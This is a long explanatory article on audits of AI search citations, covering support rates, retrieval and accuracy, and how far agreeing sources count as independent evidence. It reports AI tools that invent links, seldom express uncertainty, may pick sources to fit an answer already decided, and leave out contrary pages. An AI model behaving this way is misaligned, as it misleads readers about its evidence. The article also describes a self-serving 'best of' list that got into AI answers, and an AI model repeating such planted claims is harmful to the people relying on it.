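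Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page. If a real page disappears before the archive copies it, their method counts its address as invented, so some of the "hallucinated" addresses were probably real once.

Software can detect a dead link much more easily than a reference that exists but has nothing to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) describes an audit of academic surveys written by several research agents, in which the auditors looked up each reference in a database of scholarly publications. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references in 20 surveys, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields.

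### Deep research reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests deep research agents, which write long reports with many citations. Experts in 22 fields wrote its 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model extracted every statement with a link from each report, removed duplicates where the same page was cited for the same fact, and judged whether the page contained enough evidence for the statement. Du and colleagues call the resulting score citation accuracy, which is a form of citation precision.

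Perplexity's deep research agent scored 90.2%, Grok's 83.6%, Gemini's 81.4% and OpenAI's 78.0%. Scores ranged far more widely among ordinary models with a search tool, from 39.4% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perplexity had both the best of the four agents and the worst of the search models, so a reader can infer little about how well a product cites from the company that makes it.

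These scores leave out statements that have no link, and there can be many of them. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents. Two of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, scored 4.8 and 1.0 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited a source for a claim. Smolagents still had the best factuality score of the three.

The audit with the newest models is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 14 models in the same kind of research agent on 130 queries. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the statement, and whether the page supported the facts in the statement.

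| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did well on the first two tests, but their scores on the third ranged from 38.9% to 76.8%. In this audit, links often led to real pages about the right subject that did not support the statement, so a reader who clicked on one could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the citation was fine.

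Newer versions didn't always score better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models now have successors, which may not cite more accurately even if they are more capable in other ways.

### Eight engines and 200 news excerpts

The worst and perhaps best-known figures come from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

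Many of the links led to error pages, including links in 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers. The tools' answers seldom expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 answers included any sign of uncertainty.

The 60% comes from a test in which the tools had to trace a piece of text to its origin. It is not the share of AI search answers that are wrong or the share of citations that fail, though people sometimes quote it that way. Few people ask a search engine to do this task, although Google's ordinary search found every one of these articles within its first three results. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the testers expected a tool to decline in those cases. The testers also treated citing a republished copy as a failing. When ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, that was bad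 for *USA Today*, but a reader checking a fact would have found the same text there.

The testers ran each query once, in February 2025, and warned against extending the results to other models. The test is still good evidence that the tools of that time tended to output an invented link rather than a message that they had none. It doesn't measure how often a link in an ordinary answer supports the sentence before it.

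### Why the rates are so far apart

The results of these audits run from 39% to about 90%.

| Audit | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, four engines | Sentences that their own citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, four engines | Citations that support their sentence | 74.5% |
| Du and colleagues, four research agents | Pairs of a statement and a page that supports it | 78% to 90% |
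| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | Citations whose page supports the statement | 39% to 77% |
| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | Claims that any page cited in the overview supports | 89.0% |

The tests differ too much to show whether models are getting better or worse at citing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.7% in Du and colleagues' 2025 test. The best model in Onweller and colleagues' audit, the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, even though some of the questions came from the same collection. Claude is unlikely to have become that much worse at citing. Onweller and colleagues probably used a stricter test and ran the models differently.

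How often a cited page supports a statement depends on the task, as it did in 2023 between short factual questions and essay questions. Many queries in the AI Overviews study were about sport, where a typical claim is a score or date that many pages state outright. A report on a specialist research question has to combine material from many pages, so its sentences are less likely to match any single page.

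Auditors also disagree about which sentence a link belongs to. Liu and colleagues counted only the links inside the sentence. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in deep research reports, annotators also look at earlier sentences and paragraphs and any list of sources at the end. Onweller and colleagues applied a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without its own link. If that link was meant only for the last sentence, the others count as failures.

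The answer also depends on whether several pages can support a claim jointly. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents partly on how well they cite, includes an example in its instructions for a citation judge. The claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. One page gives the launch date and another gives the sum. The instructions allow the judge to read the two pages together, so they support the claim. Onweller and colleagues judged each page separately, and under their method a strict judge would fail both.

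The measured rate of support depends partly on how much a judge may infer. Under the *Dr.Credit* instructions, judges accept a paraphrase but reject an inference that is merely plausible. By that standard, the claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end should fail, because the cited page gave the time of the previous year's ceremony. Xu and colleagues labelled the claim vague and counted it as supported. Counting all the vague claims as unsupported would have raised their rate of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 15.4%.

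The studies also differ in how they treat pages that a program can't open. Rao and colleagues left out sites that block automated visitors, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted blocked and paywalled pages as broken links. Xu and colleagues kept whatever text was visible above a paywall, so a claim from further down the article would look unsupported. This affected less than 1% of the pages in their study, but it could matter much more for an engine that relies heavily on newspapers or academic journals.

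The result depends on so many choices that a single percentage for "AI citations" means very little. Even a well-defined rate is hard to judge, because human authors also misreport their sources and none of these audits tested human writing the same way.

### A supported claim can still be false

All of these audits compare an answer with its sources, not with the facts. Liu and colleagues write that "verifiability is not *factuality*". They measured support because it is very difficult to decide whether any but the simplest statements are true. When a cited page supports a statement, readers can see where the statement came from and make up their own minds.

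An engine would get full marks in an audit for faithfully repeating a page that is wrong or out of date. It would also get them for an accurate sentence that answers a different question, like Bing Chat's sentences about biological evolution.

An engine's choice of which pages to cite can also affect the result. Xu and colleagues labelled the claim that *Good Grief* is a 2024 film as ambiguous, because Netflix gave that year and *The Hollywood Reporter* gave 2023. If the overview had cited only one of these pages and repeated its year, they would have had no reason to label the claim ambiguous.

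## Are answers that list more sources more accurate?

Language models usually answer more accurately when they can search, and there is some evidence that an answer is more likely to be right when a page it cites supports it. There is much weaker evidence that an answer with ten links is more accurate than one with three.

### Answers with and without retrieval

CORA is an experimental system that answers dermatology questions. It searches clinical guidelines, a textbook or published case reports, and searches again if it judges the results insufficient, for up to three rounds. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with CORA and without retrieval. The study used multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests,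 and open questions about cases published in 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Gain on test questions | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 points (92.7% to 93.0%) | 3.4 points (77.1% to 80.5%) |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 points | 10.9 points (51.3% to 62.2%) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 points | 9.9 points (55.1% to 65.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 points | 18.0 points (46.5% to 64.5%) |
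| Gemma 3 | 8.6 points (76.9% to 85.5%) | 22.7 points (37.5% to 60.2%) |

Gemma 3, the weakest model, gained the most. All five models gained more on the new cases, which they couldn't have memorized, than on the test questions. GPT-5 could already answer most of the test questions, and its gain of 0.3 points on them could easily be due to chance.

The gains apply only to questions that passed CORA's own check for sufficient evidence, which were 2,207 of the 4,855 test questions and 437 of the 998 case questions. The researchers left out the rest, so the table shows how much retrieval helps when the search has apparently succeeded.

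Retrieval matters even more for news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots in February 2026, each based on a BBC report from the same day. In a comparison with search switched on and off, accuracy was 89% to 97% with it and 51% to 61% without it. (Open questions were harder. In a one-day check, overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the researchers removed the answer options.)

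Over 70% of the chatbots' errors came from retrieval, and only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. In the retrieval errors, the search either found nothing useful or found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%.

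### Retrieving more passages

Retrieving more passages can make answers more accurate, but a lot depends on which passages the search finds. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) compares search methods by having the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer the same questions with passages from each. On questions taken from longer conversations, it reports that the model answered 6.4% correctly with no passages. With five passages, the model answered 31.4% correctly using a standard search method and 47.3% using the best one. It answered 60.1% correctly when given the passages that the dataset labels as the right ones.

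Each extra passage makes it more likely that the model's input contains the needed fact, but may also add irrelevant or misleading text. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts checked 16 retrieved passages per question and found only 21.8% of them relevant. As more passages were retrieved, coverage of the necessary information rose slowly and the share of relevant passages fell.

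The best number of passages varies a great deal. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at three passages in one specialist field and five in another, then declined. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), it levelled off at ten. With more than ten, accuracy fell on two sets of difficult science and mathematics questions because the model started to return blank answers. But on questions about very long documents, *LooGLE v2* (2025) found that models generally did worse with fewer passages.

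The quality of the search may explain part of this variation. If a search program usually ranks the right passage first, the second and third mostly add noise, but if it often misses, the model may need a longer list to get the answer at all. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests this explanation for why its strongest search method worked best with only one or two documents.

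Passages that resemble the right one seem to be especially harmful. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tested two small models with a passage that contained the answer, then added 19 that closely matched the question but didn't contain the answer. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 52.5% to 24.5% for Phi-2 and from 51.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5. Replacing 15 of the 19 with poorer matches raised Phi-2's share to 30.5%, so most of the loss remained. Larger models may well lose less accuracy.

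Larger models still struggle when an answer needs several facts from different places. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 questions that each required two to four facts from separate news articles. The top ten retrieved passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the researchers gave the models every needed article, mixed with 20 others, the scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%, respectively.

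Even 200 passages didn't close the gap when the models had to cite their evidence. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and the search had to cover all 609 articles. Still, it illustrates a problem that readers can't easily detect, where an answer's ten links all lead to relevant pages but the one fact that would have changed the answer is missing.

The model may also not see all of a retrieved page, because systems often shorten the retrieved text to fit a limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions for which the search had found every necessary paragraph, and in 27% of them this shortening removed the answer. Models averaged 0.20 out of 1 on those questions, compared with 0.61 when the answer was kept.

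### When a citation supports the answer

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether answers with a supporting citation are more likely to be correct. For 192 of the multiple-choice questions, three physicians each saw the answer CORA generated with Llama 4 and rated whether each cited passage supported it. The researchers classed an answer as supported if at least two of the physicians found at least one supporting passage. CORA was right in 92.9% of the supported answers and 65.8% of the others.

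CORA was correct in 143 of 154 supported answers and 25 of 38 unsupported ones, so answers with a supporting citation were clearly more likely to be correct. But CORA gave only 24 wrong answers, and 11 of them had a citation that most of the physicians considered supportive. Chanda and colleagues treat the support in these cases as only apparent, reasoning that no source could truly support a wrong answer. That goes a little too far, because a source can be wrong too.

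The physicians saw the answer before they rated the passages. They were told to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but a physician who agreed with CORA may still have been more likely to rate a passage as supporting it. Difficult questions may also have had more wrong answers and fewer useful passages. In that case, support would still help predict accuracy, but adding a supporting page to an answer wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

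Google's AI Overviews were no more accurate when they listed more sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected overviews for 3,481 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from a test set with marking criteria that physicians had written for each question, and a language model graded the overviews against those criteria. A second program checked each cited statement against the pages linked to it.

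The share of supported statements in an overview was almost unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that better-supported overviews always scored higher. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. These two groups are not quite comparable, because the uncited overviews tended to answer longer and riskier questions.

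The results for CORA and AI Overviews are less contradictory than they look. CORA had to choose one option, and the physicians rated the evidence for that choice. Overviews make about seven statements each, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. An overview can therefore have a good source for every statement and still omit advice a patient needs.

Measurement error may also have hidden a weak relationship. The checking program agreed with people on 81% of statements and was stricter than they were. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support. Xu and colleagues found 94.8% for health claims, but with simpler questions and a more lenient test. On short, single questions, Agnoli and colleagues did find a positive correlation of 0.06.

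They also suggest that Google's model may post-rationalize, meaning that it decides on an answer first and then finds pages to cite for it. If so, the cited pages would have little influence on whether the answer was right. They couldn't test this because they had no versions of the same answers written without retrieval.

### Does the number of citations predict accuracy?

Few studies directly compare the number of citations with accuracy. Chanda and colleagues did so to check whether leaving out questions for which CORA cited more than five passages would distort their sample. They wanted to exclude these questions because the physicians would have had too much to read. CORA was right on 89.6% of the 249 questions with more than five cited passages and 86.4% of the remaining 1,958.

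The difference of 3.2 points is not statistically significant (P = 0.20). If the number of citations had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a range for the true difference from one point in favour of fewer citations to seven points in favour of more, so answers with many citations may have a modest advantage or none at all.

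Even a real difference in accuracy wouldn't show that the extra citations had helped. The model received ten passages for every question, and only the number it cited varied. A well-known fact appears in more passages and is also easier to get right, so answers about it could have more citations and be more accurate without one causing the other.

Among the six news chatbots, the share of answers with at least one citation did not predict accuracy either. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. The rank correlation across all six was 0.31, well within what chance would produce. The number of links per answer looks like a slightly better predictor, since Gemini 3 Flash gave the most (4.0) and was the most accurate, while GPT-4o mini gave the fewest (1.3) and was the least accurate. However,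 GPT-4o mini is an older and smaller model, which would explain its low score regardless of links. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that finding the right source and reading it correctly matters more than the number of citations.

The number of sources often depends more on the product than on the question, as with Claude's ten references per answer. *Sources of Truth* (2026) recorded the citations in answers to mental health questions. In English, Perplexity gave 9.7 sources on average, with little variation, and Google's AI Overviews gave 12.9. A few extremely long lists raised ChatGPT's average to 32.3, but its typical answer had about as many sources as the others.

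### What a count of links leaves out

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how many sources an answer links to separately from what those sources support. It uses two matrices for each answer, both with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The citation matrix marks the sources each statement cites, and the support matrix marks the sources that support it, whether or not the answer cites them there.

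Suppose an engine makes four statements about Ana's swimming pool and lists five pages, A to E. This table combines the two grids.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pool opens at 9 a.m. | Cited, supports | Cited, supports | Cited, supports | | |
| 2. A swim costs €5. | Supports | Cited | | | |
| 3. The café is open. | | | | | Cited |
| 4. Parking is free. | | | | Cited, supports | |

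Four of the answer's six citations lead to a page that supports the statement they are cited for. Page A gives the price, but the engine cited page B for it. No page mentions the café. Now suppose the engine finds two more pages that give the same opening time and cites both for statement 1.

| Measure | Definition | Five pages | Seven pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (precision) | Supporting citations ÷ all citations | 4/6 | 6/8 |
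| Citation thoroughness | Supporting citations ÷ all marks in the support matrix | 4/5 | 6/7 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Uncited sources | Sources that no statement cites ÷ listed sources | 0/5 | 0/7 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that can support every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 2/5 | 2/7 |

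Precision rises from 67% to 75%, but the café statement still has no support and the price still links to the wrong page. The two new pages may be copies of page A. Source necessity is the only measure that gets worse, because pages A and D are enough to support every supported statement. Moving the price link from page B to page A would have helped Ana more, raising precision to 5/6, or 83%, without adding a link.

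DeepTRACE also has three measures of the answer text itself: how much of it is relevant to the question, whether it gives only one side of a debate, and whether it does so with great confidence.

### Sources and support in six systems

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues applied these measures to public answer engines, using 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts. The table below shows the averages for five deep research agents and GPT-5's ordinary web search, ordered from most sources listed to fewest.

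| System | Sources listed | Uncited sources | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

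Across the six systems, those that listed more sources tended to make fewer unsupported statements, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of about 0.54. Six systems are too few to establish a pattern, since a random ordering would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 30% of the time. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 deep research and had six times its rate of unsupported statements, which fits Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' conclusion that listing more sources doesn't guarantee better support. But Copilot listed the fewest sources and did worse than YouChat.

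Longer lists also have an advantage on this measure, because a statement counts as supported if any listed source supports it, even one the answer never cites. About 15% of pages were unreadable and were excluded, which could make some supported statements look unsupported.

The figures have other weaknesses. A language model filled in the support matrix, and its judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62) in a check of 100 cases. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the published table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, of which three or four (58%) were accurate. Yet if 97.5% of its relevant statements lacked support, its answers averaged far less than one supported relevant statement each.

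The published percentages for source necessity are also hard to interpret, because the description of the measure doesn't match the method named for calculating it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe it as the share of sources needed to support all the statements that have support, which is 2/5 in Ana's example. But the method they name finds a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of pages and statements, in any mixture, that includes at least one end of every connection between a page and a statement it supports. In the example, that set has three members (statement 1, page A and page D), which would give 3/5. If the set can contain only pages, it needs A, B, C and D, which would give 4/5.

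Like the other audits, DeepTRACE measures support, and accuracy may follow a different pattern.

### More searching by the same model

YouChat and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides the length of their source lists. Onweller and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, keeping the model the same and varying how much research it could do. They capped tool calls, such as web searches, at seven levels from 2 to 150 and measured how often the cited pages supported the statements.

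| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell for both models, though much further for GPT-5.4. At every level, at least 92% of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more material is more likely to mix up the contents of different pages. In their main comparison of models, more citations also went with weaker support. OpenAI's models gave the most citations but had lower rates of support than the best of Anthropic's, and GPT-5 Mini, with 1,272 cited passages, had the lowest rate of any commercial model.

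Overload is a plausible explanation, but the test doesn't rule out others. A model that has done more research may also write more detailed statements, which are harder to match to a single page. The test measured only whether the cited pages supported the statements, so it doesn't show whether the reports became more or less accurate with more research.

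## When do several sources count as more evidence than one?

An engine may cite five pages for a statement, and all five may contain it. The pages could count as five pieces of evidence or only one, depending on why they agree.

### How agreement adds up

A page is evidence for a claim if it would be more likely to contain the claim when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

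Likelihood ratio = probability that the page contains the claim if it is true ÷ probability that the page contains the claim if it is false

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a local website would give 9 a.m. as the opening time of Ana's swimming pool on Easter Monday if the pool does open then, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3. A page that would give 9 a.m. either way has a ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence.

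To work out how confident Ana should be, we multiply her starting odds by the ratio. If she starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%), one such page takes her to 3 to 1 (75%). A second, independent page with the same ratio takes her to 9 to 1 (90%), and five take her to 243 to 1 (99.6%). But if the other four pages are copies of the first, her odds stay at 3 to 1 (75%), even though the five links might look much the same on her screen.

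Her starting odds matter too. If the pool has been closed on almost every Easter Monday she can remember, she might start with odds of 1 to 81 that it is open. Five independent pages would raise those odds to 3 to 1, but five copies of one page would raise them only to 1 to 27, a probability of less than 4%.

Two pages are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, knowing what one page contains doesn't help us predict what the other contains. In particular, if the claim is false, a mistake on one page doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the other. Independent pages can still agree because both are accurate, as when two timetables both list the pool's actual hours.

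Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reports is true. The copies would agree whether the report was true or false, so each one after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

### Counting experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge either one's arguments. He asked whether the novice should side with the expert whom more of the other experts support. Goldman thought that the number of supporters is often weak evidence by itself. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour is no more credible from the fourth person than from the first if all four merely passed it on.

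Goldman made the argument with likelihood ratios. When experts X and Y both believe a claim, the combined ratio is:

Ratio for X × (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

If Y always repeats X's opinion, both probabilities are 100%, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinion only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

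Suppose the council's website has a ratio of 3, and the local newspaper usually reprints the council's opening times but sometimes phones the pool first. The newspaper prints the council's 9 a.m. with a probability of 90% if that time is right and 45% if it is wrong. Dividing 90% by 45% gives 2, and multiplying that by the council's 3 gives a combined ratio of 6. Ana's even odds become 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is higher than the 75% she would get from the council alone but lower than the 90% from two independent pages.

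A small group can also outweigh a large one. If three independent experts each have a ratio of 3, together they contribute 27 to 1 in favour of a claim. A hundred followers of one opposing expert contribute only 3 to 1 against it, which leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour.

John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts are connected can reasonably assume they are independent until there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third party. Assuming independence looks even less safe on the web, where copying a page takes seconds.

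Some philosophers think Goldman went too far. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even wholly dependent opinions can deserve some weight. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains the argument with a logic exam. A cheating student sees that Anna gave one answer and Beth and Chad gave the opposite one. All three are about equally good at logic, but Chad copied Beth. If Chad copied blindly, his answer adds nothing to Beth's. If he first checked some of Beth's work or made sure she was reliable, his copying is some evidence that Beth is right.

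Lackey and Goldman disagree less than they seem to. Goldman also gave weight to someone who hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert missed and finds that those objections fail. Both would give partial weight to the newspaper that sometimes phones the pool. They differ more over whether to call its agreement dependent.

Barnett argues that some agreement adds no evidence, and proposes a test for it. If learning one opinion lets you predict the others with certainty, together they are worth only as much as one. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people judge it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. Dawn concludes that a particular chicken is female, and everyone else concludes that it is male. None of the millions copied anyone, but they all used the same method, so if nobody has misapplied either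 method, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely.

### When the engine looks for agreement

The calculations so far assume that agreement played no part in choosing the pages. An engine that writes its answer first and then finds pages to cite chooses them because they agree.

Suppose an AI search engine drafts a sentence and then looks for five pages that agree with it. Because the web is large, the engine finds five for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A reader who sees the five links learns only that the search succeeded. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, which raises a 50% chance that the claim is true to about 61%. If she treated the links as five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, she would be 99.6% confident from the same starting point. The links are weak evidence even if the five writers never read each other's pages, because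 the engine would have skipped any page that disagreed.

The value of the links therefore depends on how often the engine could find five agreeing pages for a false claim. If it could do so for only 5% of false claims, the same five links would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 95%. That share is probably small for invented football scores and large for popular health myths. Asking for ten pages instead of five helps only if the longer search fails more often for false claims than for true ones.

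A failed search would give Ana stronger evidence than a successful one. In the original example, the engine fails for 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so if she starts with even odds that the claim is true, learning of a failure should lower them to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. She can learn of the failure only if the engine reports it.

Showing the pages that disagree changes the calculation, because the reader can then see how many pages support each answer. Suppose the engine shows every relevant page it finds, whatever the page contains, and the pages are independent. As before, each page gives 9 a.m. with a probability of 60% if that is right and 20% if the pool is closed. Suppose also that each page lists the pool as closed with a probability of 20% if 9 a.m. is right and 60% if the pool is closed. A disagreeing page then has a ratio of one third, which cancels the ratio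 of three from an agreeing page.

| Pages that agree | Pages that disagree | Odds that the pool opens at 9 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

An engine that showed only agreeing pages would display the same five links in every row. Adding one disagreeing page for balance wouldn't solve this, since Ana still couldn't tell whether it was the only page that disagreed or one of seven.

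AI search engines that read pages before writing an answer often cite only some of those pages. If they leave out pages that contradict the answer, the remaining links are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

The reader's wording can also affect which pages a search returns. *Conspiracy Theories on Google* (Parker, 2026) describes research at the Queensland University of Technology on what people find when they look up conspiracy theories. Someone who checks a claim about aircraft trails using the vocabulary of people who believe it is more likely to get pages by those people. The results may then agree with each other mainly because of how the search was worded.

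### How pages come to share a mistake

News agencies supply the same report to many outlets, and each outlet publishes it under its own name. Five newspapers can therefore repeat one reporter's error. An answer that cited both a *USA Today* article and a Yahoo News copy of it would have two links but only one source.

Wikipedia causes a similar problem because anyone may reuse its text. It was the most cited site in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, with 1,189 citations, or 3.6% of the total. A Wikipedia article and a page that copied it count as one source. That source may still be strong, since a good Wikipedia article draws on several independent works.

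Copying can also be circular. Suppose somebody adds the wrong opening time to an online article about Ana's pool, a newspaper copies it, and an editor of the article then cites the newspaper as the source. Each page now has a reference, even though nobody has checked the time with the pool.

AI-written text makes such circles easier to start. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) recounts an investigation into a Texas businessman who seemed to be struggling to fund one oil refinery. Shortly before publication, the reporters opened the website of another company he had incorporated. It described more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. The company existed, but the website's description of it was made up, and the phone numbers listed online for it also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Elliott blames an "AI-fueled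 feedback loop" involving the website and Google's search engine. The reporters had doubts because they had already spent weeks on court and property records, which few people looking up a company will have done.

In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, about 28% of the pages Copilot cited were AI-generated, compared with about 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because the detection program wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated text. Nearly all of the AI-generated pages (97%) came from outside the 25 most cited sites, so readers may well not recognize the source.

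AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, but two of them can contain the same error even if neither copied the other, because the same model, or models with similar training, wrote both. They resemble Barnett's millions of chicken-watchers, who all rely on one method. The audit found 28 AI-generated pages among the citations from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", so in those cases one AI system cited another's output as a source.

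Even authors' names can point to a common origin. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen keep appearing in the academic record. A reader who sees two such authors agree would naturally count two experts, even if both names have the same origin.

### Sources with something to gain

A source can be independent of all the others and still be weak evidence. If a hotel would describe itself as the best in town whether or not it was, its description has a ratio close to 1. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, which would explain part of the gap. To the extent that sponsorship biased the results,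 praise for a drug is weaker evidence when its maker paid for the study, and criticism is probably stronger evidence.

Answer engines do cite sources of this sort. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions* describes a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product or service of a given kind. The pages ChatGPT cited most were "best of" lists, including some in which a company had ranked itself first. The article's author then published a list of the best search-marketing agencies in Sydney that included the author's own website. Within two weeks, AI tools were including the website in their answers about the best such agencies in Sydney. This was one person's trial, but the result is easy to explain, because the list did contain the recommendation.

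An audit of support would pass such a citation, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a separate check in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*. Under this check, an answer leaves out something important if it meets four conditions. The source has a connection relevant to the question, the answer adopts the source's claim, the connection affects how a reader should interpret the claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the connection. If the auditors can't settle one of the four, the case stays open, so they don't presume that a source with no visible ties is independent. This rule applies Goldman's answer to Pollock. Zhou and colleagues have tried the check only on artificial records, so they have no figures for how often real answers fail it.

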